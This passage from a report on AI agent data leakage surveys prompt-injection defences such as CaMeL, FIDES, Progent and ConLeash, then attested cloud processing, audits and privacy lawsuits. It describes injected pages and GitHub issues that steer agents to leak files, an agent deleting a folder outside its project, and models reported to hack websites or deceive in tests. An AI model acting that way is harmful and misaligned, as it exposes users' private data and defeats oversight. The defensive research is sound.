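3. A second model, which has no tools, reads both and writes the comparison.
4. The interpreter, which has recorded the sources of every value, checks the security policy and then posts the comparison.

A malicious page could distort the comparison but could not add a step that emails the price list to a stranger. CaMeL trusts the user's request, the tool descriptions and the interpreter.

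Researchers have tested CaMeL mostly on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted prompt injections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with "comparable task performance". But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on the banking tasks.

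The difference may be partly due to settings, because CaMeL can run with its two models separated but without a policy on where data may go. This setting keeps most of the agent's usefulness, but CaMeL can enforce a user's choice of recipient only when policy checks are on.

Some of the loss seems to come from CaMeL's particular design. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a rival system with its policies enabled completed about twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL.

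Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. Suppose a program sets a public value to "yes", then changes it to "no" only if a private bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the value as private. Yet anyone who sees "yes" learns that the balance is high. The researchers built an alternative with computer-checked proofs that its tracking is sound. It resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs and completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. The proofs cover how labels spread, so they don't protect a file that somebody labels wrongly at the start.

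CaMeL has another weakness when several agents work together. Each agent treats a message from another agent as its user's instruction, so untrusted text can become trusted when one agent passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built an attack that succeeded even though CaMeL protected every agent. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it on each agent. An extension that sends instructions and data through separate channels reduced the rate to 0.0%. They ran these tests without data policies, so the figures do not measure how well CaMeL controls who receives private data.

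### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the planner

Costa and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft. When a tool returns data less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Ana's agent could ask a second model that has no tools to write the comparison, then post the result using the variable's name, without reading it. The decision to post remains trusted because the competitor's text never reached the planning model.

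Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, which leaves very little room for a malicious instruction.

The researchers assumed that the user's messages, the models and the tool descriptions were trustworthy. They tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, mainly with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. An ordinary agent allowed 152 successful attacks. Hiding the data reduced this to 21, and adding policy checks reduced it to zero.

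| Tasks completed without an attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The paper highlights that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent is the one in the second row of the table. The simple average of the completion rates in the four columns is about 84% for the unprotected agent and 50% for FIDES, so protection lowered completion by about 34 percentage points. A better model, OpenAI's o1, reduced the loss by raising FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

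Some of the lost work was unavoidable because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

The figure of zero also depends on unusually good labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so none of those attacks could arrive through a field wrongly labelled as trusted. A company labelling its own data would not know in advance where attacks would come from.

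FIDES does not stop indirect leaks either. If an agent posts publicly only when a private balance is high, the post reveals that the balance is high, even if it contains no private text. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would essentially forbid public actions after the agent reads anything private.

### Progent: rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the details of each tool call instead of tracking where data came from. For Ana's request, a rule could permit the posting tool only when the destination is the private channel. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

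A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that tests logical statements, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If so, someone must approve the change. Changes that only narrow the agent's permissions take effect automatically. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of changes needed approval.

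Progent reduced the success rate of the AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and of attacks on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. These tests assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the AgentDojo rules properly, no attack succeeded.

Progent needs no labels on files, which helps explain why it blocks so little work, but it also misses some leaks. In the paper's example, a rule fixes the recipient of a Slack message and allows any text in it. If Ana asked for a public post about only the competitor's page, a similar rule would allow a blog post containing her private prices, which information flow control would refuse.

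### Comparing the results

| System | What it trusts | What it checks | Attacks stopped | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMOS | Tools and their labels | Each tool's label against the session's | The one case tried | Not measured |
| CaMeL | User's request, tool descriptions, interpreter | Sources of each value in a tool call | Nearly all on AgentDojo | Half of banking success with policy checks on |
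| FIDES | User's request, models, tool descriptions | Labels on the call and its inputs | All 152 on AgentDojo | 34 points on average with GPT-4o |
| Progent | User's request, whoever approves expansions | Tool name and inputs | From 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo | Little |

These rows cannot be ranked against each other, because the researchers used different models, attacks and policies. AgentDojo is also out of date. *APPA* (2026) omits it because the newest models resist its injections without any defence.

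Attacks still succeeded on another test, Bench-Corp, where control versions of APPA and FIDES with open policies let 30% to 39.5% of them through. With its protections on, APPA, which aims to let an agent recover after a refusal, stopped all 600 attacks and completed 88% to 90% of the 200 tasks, depending on the model. The control versions completed 90% to 92.5%, so strong protection may now reduce task completion much less than the early results suggested.

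### Letting users approve a boundary

All four systems enforce a policy, but the policy still has to reflect what the user wants. Li and colleagues built ConLeash to turn a user's answers to permission prompts into narrower rules.

When an agent tries to email a brochure, ConLeash lets the user choose which files the agent may attach and who may receive them. It records the approval as a boundary with four parts: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. A later call goes ahead without a prompt only if it falls within an approved boundary on all four.

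Users can also set fixed prohibitions in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash tracks sensitive data through later steps, so compressing a file does not bypass the prohibition.

The researchers replayed 50 real work sessions in which agents crossed an earlier boundary 291 times. In one session, an agent that had been working in one project deleted a folder in another. ConLeash caught 278 of the crossings, Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and permanent approval of the whole tool caught none. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used its definition of a boundary, whereas auto mode looks for dangerous actions. They acknowledge that the two systems address different problems.

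In a study of 16 people, participants chose "always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. The higher rate is less worrying than it would be with ordinary prompts, because each ConLeash approval applied only within a limited boundary. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash. All 16 said they would trust it over auto mode if ConLeash would ask for permission and auto mode would proceed, but the question was hypothetical, which makes the cautious answer easier to choose.

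ConLeash uses a language model to describe each call, which took 4.69 seconds per call in the tests and sometimes produced errors. It also assumes that MCP servers are not malicious. Its boundaries work well for specifying which data may move and who may receive it, but they cannot yet express a time limit such as "allow for today". No software on the user's machine can control how long a recipient keeps the data.

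### Anumati: recording acceptance and adherence

Companies also set conditions on how agents may use their services. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a way for an agent to record that it accepted those conditions and then followed them. Kadaboina had earlier built a system that recorded people's acceptance of terms of service, and found that the median user spent less than four seconds on the page. The records proved that people had clicked, but not that they had understood or complied with the terms.

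Under Anumati, a service publishes its policy as separate clauses. The agent records whether it understands and accepts each one. Before each action, it records which clause it considered, what it decided and why. The agent must accept the policy again whenever the policy changes or the agent's model or tools change, since a different model may interpret the same clause differently.

In a demonstration, a data-analysis service prohibited combining session data to profile people's behaviour. The calling agent blocked its own request when the stated purpose was profiling and went ahead when it was statistical analysis. Kadaboina also used a model checker, which explores every possible sequence of events within set limits, and found no case in which the agent used the service without first recording consent.

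The weakness is that the agent writes its own records. A dishonest agent could record that it understood a prohibition and then ignore it. Kadaboina acknowledges that this creates false evidence, but argues that the records would still be an improvement because a recorded promise makes bad faith easier to prove.

A more basic problem for the person whose data is at stake is that Anumati does not show what a service did with it. It shows that an agent accepted the service's terms, perhaps without the user ever seeing them. An agent could have kept perfect Anumati records while postmark-mcp copied every email the agent sent.

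### Whether a predicted choice is consent

Another way to reduce permission prompts is to predict the user's answers. Li and colleagues describe research in which a language model learns from a user's past permission decisions to predict the next one. They object that a prediction can be wrong, so this method cannot guarantee that an agent respects a firm limit.

There is a reasonable case for predicting what users would approve instead of asking them. People approve many prompts without reading them, so a good model of their considered preferences might match their wishes better than their hurried approvals do.

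A model that predicts whether a user would approve a request may have only past clicks to learn from. Users approve more than 90% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so a program that always predicted "approve" would usually be right but would protect nobody. If users also tend to approve dangerous commands, a model that predicted their clicks accurately would repeat their mistakes. The model should be judged on the few requests a user would refuse after understanding them, but examples of those are the hardest to collect.

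Consent has to come from the person, so even a correct prediction that they would agree is not consent by itself. If Ana would have agreed to send her price list to an accountant but nobody asked her, the transfer may be harmless, but she has not authorised it.

The user could, however, delegate some decisions in advance. If she tells the agent to use its judgement about sharing files with Ben, it follows her instruction when it shares a file it predicts she would want him to have. That instruction would not cover a new recipient. It is also safer for the agent to ask or refuse based on a prediction than to proceed based on one, because a wrong refusal usually causes only a delay, whereas nobody can reliably undo a disclosure.

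### The cost of labels and refusals

Labelling data by hand takes a lot of work, and Ntousakis names it as the main limitation of SAMOS. Costa and colleagues point out that software can assign some labels automatically. It can take the permitted readers of an email from its sender and recipients, and treat every web page as public and untrusted. Old files that nobody has classified are much harder to label, and they are also a gap in Microsoft's rules for Copilot.

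Labels also have to stay with the data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that restrictions must remain enforceable across tasks and agents. If Ana's agent saves the comparison and another agent opens it next week without its label, the system won't block the public post.

Broad labels block ordinary work because one private source can restrict everything the agent writes afterwards. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information flow control to an agent's command line and lets users approve exceptions. Without those approvals, completion fell from 88.2% to 58.8% on knowledge tasks and from 67.8% to 61.8% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. Longer tasks may lose more work. In simulations with five agents, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that some arrangements of agents lost more work as the number of connected tool calls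 rose from 4 to 20.

Asking for approval lets much of this work go ahead, but it brings back the prompts that people tend to click through. A prompt based on labels could at least be more informative by showing Ana that the comparison draws on a file only she and Ben may read, and that anyone can read the blog.

### Uploads by the vendor's own program

None of the research systems would have stopped Grok Build from uploading whole repositories, because they check only an agent's tool calls and a separate part of the program did the uploading. The easiest way to install Progent is as a proxy, which requires no changes to the agent but also misses built-in tools that do not use MCP.

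A sandbox would have to cover the vendor's whole program and its network traffic to control such an upload. A list of permitted addresses might not have stopped Grok Build's uploads, since most of the recorded ones went to the same server as the model requests. A filter would have had to decrypt the traffic to distinguish the uploads from the requests.

FIDES checks its policy only before tool calls, so Ana's price list can also reach the model provider in an ordinary model request, without a check. Costa and colleagues assume that no adversary can see these requests, but they note that the software could apply the policy before each one as well. The provider would then count as a recipient, and the agent could send it the price list only if Ana had included the provider among the file's permitted readers. Once the provider has the file, the label on Ana's machine cannot control what happens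 to it.

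## Cloud services that let a client verify the software handling their data

A wire capture cannot show what happens to a file after it reaches an AI provider, and most providers ask customers to trust their policies. A few cloud services instead let the customer's device check which software a server is running before sending it any data. Apple introduced the best-known of these, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Meta and Google have since built similar systems. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) contrasts a promise about how a service handles data with technical limits on what it can do.

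### What planted secrets reveal about a provider

Outsiders can learn a little about an ordinary provider's servers by putting traceable decoys, called canaries, in their prompts. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services over several months. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a fake Amazon cloud key. If somebody tried the key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from.

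OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company, which passes requests on to many providers, had dropped three of them. OpenRouter also withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models), some only as a precaution. At least three providers showed signs of a breach, and all three learned of it from Dragos. The article's Chinese edition, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), adds that in two of the breaches some of the stolen requests had been marked for ZDR.

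As in the Grok Build tests, getting no signal proves little, because a provider could store a prompt for years without anyone trying the key in it.

### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software a distant computer is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that hides a program's memory from the rest of the machine and from its administrators.

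Suppose a phone needs a cloud model to summarise a private message. The exchange works roughly as follows:

1. When the server starts, its hardware measures the software by calculating a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Any change to the measured code produces a different fingerprint.
2. The hardware signs the measurement, together with a public key that belongs to that server.
3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the measurement in a public list of approved software.
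4. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the message with a new key, then encrypts that key so that only the attested server can recover it.
5. The server decrypts the message in protected memory, writes the summary and discards the message.

If a check fails, the phone keeps the key and sends nothing.

Step 3 can involve several separate checks. In *confidential processing*, jer and extro (2026) describe a smaller service, a journal app made by their company, sol pbc, that can send work to a model in Microsoft's cloud. The app checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement of what software the machine started, and NVIDIA's evidence about the graphics chip that runs the model. It also refuses servers with outdated firmware. The expected values are part of the open-source app, so the company cannot change what the app accepts without visibly releasing a new version.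 jer and extro are describing their own product, but they also published the gaps they know about.

A measurement identifies the software that is running but doesn't show whether it handles data safely. A program that saved every message to disk would still have a valid measurement, so someone has to examine the software behind each one.

### Why the list has to be public and append-only

A public list of approved software versions lets researchers see the fingerprint of every version that users' devices will accept. If the provider kept the list private, it could show auditors a harmless version and approve another that copied messages. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's commitment that devices will send data only to servers that can prove they run "publicly listed software".

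The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but cannot remove or alter old ones without detection. Suppose Apple ran a version of its server software that stored users' messages for a week, then replaced it. Its fingerprint would stay in the log, and anyone with a copy of that version could match it to the fingerprint. Apple could still release such a version, but doing so secretly would be much harder. xAI, by contrast, could switch Grok Build's uploads on or off from its server without leaving any public record.

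However, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's announcement of the system, gave the company up to 90 days after a log entry to publish the corresponding software. A phone may therefore accept a version that no independent researcher has yet been able to read.

A public list also doesn't stop an attacker who has compromised one server from trying to steer a particular person's requests to it. Apple calls its protection against this "non-targetability". Meta and Google hide users' network addresses behind relays that other companies run, and Google also separates the user's identity from the request. These measures would probably help less with a coding agent, since source code often contains the name of the company that owns it.

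### What researchers can inspect in Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment that runs the server software, with minor modifications, on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can check the log's consistency, download each release, run it with demonstration models and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple also publishes the source code for some key components under a restrictive licence, but for the rest researchers have to work from the compiled programs, which is slower. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

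This openness has already let a researcher find a serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the researcher, Drinor, found it through the research environment, and that Apple assigned it a CVE and paid him $150,000. According to Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026), the flaw let him redirect data linked to AI requests to his own machine. Attestation alone doesn't protect against such a flaw, because a server can run exactly the software Apple approved and still have it. But Drinor could find it only because Apple lets outsiders run that software, which ordinary AI services don't allow.

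In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel, NVIDIA and Google hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the same requirements as before, including that servers keep no user data after a request and that administrators have no special access to a running server. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the hardware in the Google fleet, so that nobody can add a machine without detection. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer preview period, so the earliest requests had less protection than the requirements call for.

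*PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, argued that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the signing keys. The expansion into Google's data centres partly addresses this criticism. Components there that could leak user data need attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one company's key is not enough to forge it, but Apple still decides which software its devices will trust.

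### How Meta's and Google's systems compare

Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summarising unread messages. WhatsApp's encryption normally prevents Meta from reading messages, and sending them to an ordinary AI server would have removed that protection. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promised to publish components of the system and extend its bug bounty to cover it.

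| | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Private Cloud Compute | Private Processing | Private AI Compute |
| Main hardware | Apple's chips; also Intel, NVIDIA and Google hardware since June 2026 | AMD and NVIDIA | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips |
| Public record of software | Apple's log | Log maintained by Cloudflare | Google's ledger |
| Change in 2026 | Expansion to Google Cloud | A newer model, Muse Spark | Planned long-term memory |

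Meta's users benefit from having Cloudflare, rather than Meta, maintain the record of Meta's software. The security consultancy NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on the system says that the record covers fingerprints of the model's prompts as well as the server software. The little public information on Private Processing in 2026 comes from AI CERTs, a training company, which reports that Meta now runs Muse Spark in the protected environment and discards its data when a session closes.

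Google's system was harder for outsiders to check when it launched. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that a phone checked the first server it contacted and relied on that server to check the others. Google tested its servers against internal reference values. It published fingerprints of its programs but had not yet let experts inspect the attestation evidence, which it planned to do.

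*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Google had published an updated technical description of Private AI Compute, a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of another audit. Google also plans to let the system remember information between sessions. Until now it has erased everything when a task ended, which is much easier to explain to users. The stored memory will be encrypted with keys held only on the user's devices. This could protect it well, but users will no longer be able to assume that nothing remains on the server.

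### What the independent reviews found

The most detailed public criticism concerns Meta's system. Trail of Bits spent twelve weeks reviewing it before launch and recorded 28 issues. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), rates eight as high severity, four as medium, four as low and twelve as informational. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several of the serious ones.

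Some settings were loaded after the hardware had measured the software, so a malicious insider could have changed what the server did without changing its fingerprint, and users' phones would still have accepted it. The attestation also contained nothing to show that it was fresh, so an attacker who compromised one server once could have reused its old attestation indefinitely to impersonate a genuine server. The system also relied on the firmware to report which security updates it had, although compromised firmware can report false information.

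Meta now checks those settings strictly, ties every attestation to a particular connection and reads the update level from a certificate signed by AMD. Before launch it fixed 16 issues completely and four partly. It chose not to fix the other eight, all low-severity or informational, and gave reasons for each.

NCC Group also reviewed Meta's system and made 21 findings. heise online's *Writing Help* adds these to Trail of Bits' 28 and reports 49 vulnerabilities. That total is misleading, since twelve of the Trail of Bits findings were informational and the two lists may overlap. The individual findings are still worrying, because several undermined the check that was supposed to make trust in Meta unnecessary.

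For Google, NCC Group reviewed the architecture of Private AI Compute and then some of its components between April and September 2025. In its full report, NCC Group (2025) calls its coverage reasonable overall but limited for some components, including attestation between the first servers and those that run the model. The reviewers found that the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal a user's identity under certain conditions. The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users would obscure the pattern. That is plausible if the service has enough traffic.

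Each of these reviews covered the system as it stood at the time. Meta moved to Muse Spark after the 2025 reviews, so they did not cover any new code that came with it. If auditors publish the fingerprint of the version they examined, attestation can show that a server runs that version, but it can't show that their conclusions hold for the next one.

To confirm that a server runs the published source code, outsiders also need reproducible builds, which let anyone compile that code and get the same fingerprint. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards reproducible builds but had not fully achieved them.

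### Weaknesses of the protected hardware

Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on protected hardware from AMD and Intel, and have shown that older AMD firmware could leak encryption keys. Updates can fix faulty firmware, but it is harder to stop a person with equipment and access to the machine. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's protection does not fully cover advanced physical attacks, so Meta had to add its own controls on which processors to trust.

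This weakness matters because attestation is supposed to spare users from trusting the staff of the provider and its data centre, who have the easiest physical access. Physical attacks are still much harder to carry out unnoticed than a change to a logging setting, and they affect far fewer machines at once. Apple says that in Google's data centres it supplements the protected hardware by applying the same rules on publication and administrator access to the software outside the protected environment.

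### How the usual assurances differ

Most AI companies offer audit reports and contracts instead of attestation. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines either the design of a company's controls on one date (Type 1) or whether they worked over a period (Type 2). An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for managing information security. Neither normally shows what happened to an individual customer's file on the provider's servers.

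| Assurance | What it tests | When |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of the company's controls | Once |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether the controls worked | Over a period, often a year |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company's security management | At periodic audits |
| Contractual audit right | Whatever the contract lets the customer examine | When the customer uses it |
| Open-source client | What the client program should send | Once for each version someone reads |
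| Remote attestation | Which software the server is running | At every connection or request |

Apple also uses conventional audits of how it prepares and protects its servers. The results come as SOC 3 reports, a shorter form intended for the public. Apple says the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services themselves. The latest report available in July 2026 covered the year to 30 April, so it predates the move into Google's data centres.

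These audits can still cover things that attestation cannot, such as how staff handle a security incident or who may enter a data centre. An audit right is potentially the most useful of the conventional assurances, because an auditor can ask to see storage systems, backups and access records. Such a right depends heavily on the contract's wording and the customer's bargaining power, and individual subscribers rarely have one.

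As with Grok Build, an open-source client is good evidence about what leaves the machine only if the distributed program matches the published code. It provides no evidence about the server unless the client also checks the server's attestation, as sol pbc's app does. Open-source code and attestation are much stronger together because anyone can read exactly which attestations the client will accept.

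### Why deletion is hard to prove

A provider can show an auditor that a file is missing from a particular folder, but to prove that it deleted the data, it would have to show that no copy exists anywhere else, whether in backups or logs, on staff laptops, or in another company's systems. Copying a file doesn't change the original, so an auditor can't tell from the original how many copies exist.

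Outsiders therefore have to take most deletions on trust. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, responded to OpenRouter's findings by saying that its security system had copied web addresses from some requests, including ones marked for ZDR, and that it had since deleted the addresses from its logs. No outside test could confirm this, or confirm that xAI had kept its promise to delete the code Grok Build had uploaded.

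Attestation lets a client check, before sending a message, that the server runs software that never stores messages. If it does, the provider has nothing to delete afterwards. Attestation does not help with data the provider has already received.

Encryption partly solves the problem for data that a service needs to keep. If the only keys to Google's planned memory are on a user's devices, destroying those keys would make every stored copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. The user would still have to trust that no readable copy had left the protected environment.

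### Attested processing for coding agents

Companies can already buy some of the parts for a coding agent with attested processing. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere offers business customers a model service designed so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read their data. Cohere plans to release the software that runs the models so that auditors can check whether it logs or exports anything. In November, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* described new Google hardware for running models confidentially.

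Many coding agents let the user choose the model's address, so a company could connect one to such a service. The agent, or a program between it and the service, would also have to verify the attestation and send nothing if the check failed. Without this check, an agent gets little benefit from an attested server, because it would also send its requests to an impostor that had obtained the server's address and certificate.

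Even then, attestation would cover only the model service. If a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test, the model might suggest searching the web for the error message. The agent then sends that message, including any customer names in it, to a search company. The model's server can still pass every check, because it only suggested the search.

Attestation would not have prevented the other leaks through tools either. In the GitHub demonstration, an attested model could still have read the malicious issue and put private files in a public pull request. An attested mail assistant could still have used postmark-mcp. Grok Build's separate uploader could have sent the repository to ordinary storage while the model ran on verified servers.

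This also matters for Apple, which says the expanded Private Cloud Compute handles "agentic tool-use". Google promises that no data leaves its protected environment "without explicit user intent or action", but when an agent chooses a tool, it is often unclear whether the user intended that transfer. A tool's operator could offer attestation of its own server, which the agent could check before each call. That would work for a calculation or a database search, but not for an invoice emailed to an outside accountant, because she has to read it and no hardware can attest to what she does with it.

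## What the law requires when a privacy setting does not stop collection

In September 2025, a federal jury in California awarded about $425 million to people whose data Google had collected after they switched off an activity setting. *Rodriguez v. Google* concerned mobile apps rather than AI agents, but it dealt with a problem that Grok Build's users later faced, in which data was sent even though a privacy setting was off.

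### The setting in Rodriguez v. Google

Google accounts have a "Web & App Activity" setting with an additional option that covers browsing history in Chrome and activity from other companies' apps that use Google services. The people who sued had turned this option off.

Many of those apps contain Firebase, a Google toolkit that shows developers how people use their apps. If someone tapped an advertisement in such an app, Firebase reported the tap to Google whether the setting was on or off. *Order Denying Google’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives Google's account of what happened next. Google's system checked the setting and, if it was off, stored the record under a randomly generated identifier, apart from anything tied to the person's account.

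Google argued that users should have understood that the setting did not affect other records, because the settings page told them they were choosing what to save "in your Google Account". It also argued that keeping such records was routine and harmed nobody, and that the app developers had obtained users' consent.

Judge Richard Seeborg refused to decide the case for Google without a trial. He asked what a reasonable user would have understood from the settings page and found the wording ambiguous. Google's general privacy policy did not resolve the ambiguity, because it never mentioned the setting. He wrote that consent covers only "the particular conduct, or … substantially the same conduct". He was unconvinced that permission given to an app developer could replace permission a user had withdrawn from Google. He added that if the setting did not apply to this data, it was unclear how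 anyone could refuse collection except by not having a Google account.

In 2019, a Google employee wrote that the page needed to explain that when the setting was "off", Google still logged the data but did not tie it to the account. Internal messages described the company as "intentionally vague" about this because the truth "could sound alarming to users". Google replied that employees were suggesting improvements, as they do at any large company, and that some of them did not know the setting well.

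### The verdict and the rulings since

The users brought three claims under California law and won two of them.

| Claim | What the users had to prove | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of privacy under the state constitution | A reasonable expectation of privacy and a highly offensive intrusion | Google liable |
| Intrusion upon seclusion | The same, and that Google intruded intentionally | Google liable |
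| Violation of the state's computer data access law | Google knowingly took data without permission, causing damage or loss | Google not liable |

The jury also rejected Google's defence that users had consented. The jurors may have found no "damage or loss" of the kind the statute requires, which would explain the apparent conflict with their verdict on the third claim. The foreperson told lawyers afterwards that Google's consent language "should be a little more obvious", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial*.

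*Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (The Star, 2026) puts the class at 98 million users, so the award of $425,651,947 comes to about $4.34 per user. The users' lawyers had asked the jury for $31.15 billion.

They then asked Seeborg to order Google to stop collecting the data, delete what it had, destroy any models built or modified with it and give up $2.36 billion in profits. He refused all of this in the *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). He wrote that the violation came from what Google had told its users, and that collecting the data was not illegal in itself. After the trial, Google had changed its settings page to warn that it can collect data "not associated with your account" whatever the settings. Seeborg thought this fixed the main problem. He reasoned that the damages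 had already paid users for the value of the data Google held, including its future value.

The users won damages because Google's description was misleading, but Google could continue collecting the data once it had corrected the description.

MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Seeborg rejected both Google's request to overrule the jury and the users' request for a new trial on the claim they had lost. Google had cited an appeal ruling that cleared Microsoft over similar analytics. Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, says Seeborg considered that case different because nobody had accused Microsoft of misleading its users.

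Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September but had not yet made its arguments, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026). The appeals court could still overturn the verdict.

### Which parts of the reasoning could apply to coding agents

The most useful part for users of coding agents is the test of what a reasonable user would understand from a particular setting. Under that test, a vendor could not rely on a broad privacy policy if the setting's description led people to expect something else. Evidence that the vendor kept uploaded code separate from its training data would also be of little help, because Google's separate storage did not amount to consent.

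The judge's doubts about whether one company can rely on consent given to another could also matter for agents, which pass data through model providers, tool operators and monitoring services. A user who has refused one of these companies may have accepted another's terms.

xAI would have a better argument than Google did, though. Google's page invited people to choose what information it could save, whereas the name "Improve the model" refers to one use of the data. A court might decide that a reasonable user would expect that setting to stop training and nothing else. The outcome could depend on the text beside the setting, on whether users could find any other control, and on what the company had said in its marketing.

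*Rodriguez* also differs in more basic ways. It applied California privacy law to people's activity on their own phones, and a company's source code does not fit easily into a claim about personal privacy. A trial court's rulings do not bind other courts, and the jury saw internal messages that may have no equivalent in other cases.

Plaintiffs also need to know what data a company took. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed a case about Google's Gemini assistant but allowed the users to amend their complaint. They had not been specific enough about what data Google accessed. A wire capture like the one of Grok Build could supply those details, at least for data that leaves the user's machine.

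### The Alexa case and deceptive practices

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for users to sue. It generally treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. A practice can be unfair, even if the company said nothing about it, when it causes substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

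In 2023 the FTC used these powers against Amazon over its Alexa voice assistant. Amazon repeatedly told users they could delete their voice recordings and location data. According to the complaint, it kept some of this data for years and used unlawfully retained data to improve Alexa. When parents asked it to delete their children's recordings, it left the written transcripts in some of its databases. Fox Business' *Amazon agrees to $25M settlement over Alexa unlawfully storing children's voice recordings* adds that the allegations covered Alexa users in general, and that Amazon sometimes did not tell people when it had not carried out their requests.

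Amazon denied breaking the law and agreed to pay $25 million to settle, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The penalty depended on a federal rule protecting children's data, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement alone. It can, however, obtain an order that carries penalties if the company breaks it.

The Alexa order went further than anything the users won in *Rodriguez*. It barred Amazon from using voice and location data covered by deletion requests to create or improve "any data product". A similar order against an AI company could cover training as well as storage, while a promise to delete the original files might not cover training.

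The Alexa case is also relevant to deletion promises like the one xAI made about repositories. If a company kept a copy of customers' code after announcing that it had deleted the code, that would be a fairly conventional deception case. Outsiders cannot find the copy, but the FTC can demand internal documents and testimony.

### What the FTC's 2026 inquiries cover

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent document demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The demands followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson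 confirmed the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations and that the investigation had begun that summer.

The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name the companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

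Neither of Curi's reports mentions xAI or uploads by coding agents. The FTC could find promises about retention and training in the privacy policies it requested, but that is speculation. The agency uses such demands to gather evidence, and they do not mean it has found a violation.

### What the GDPR requires

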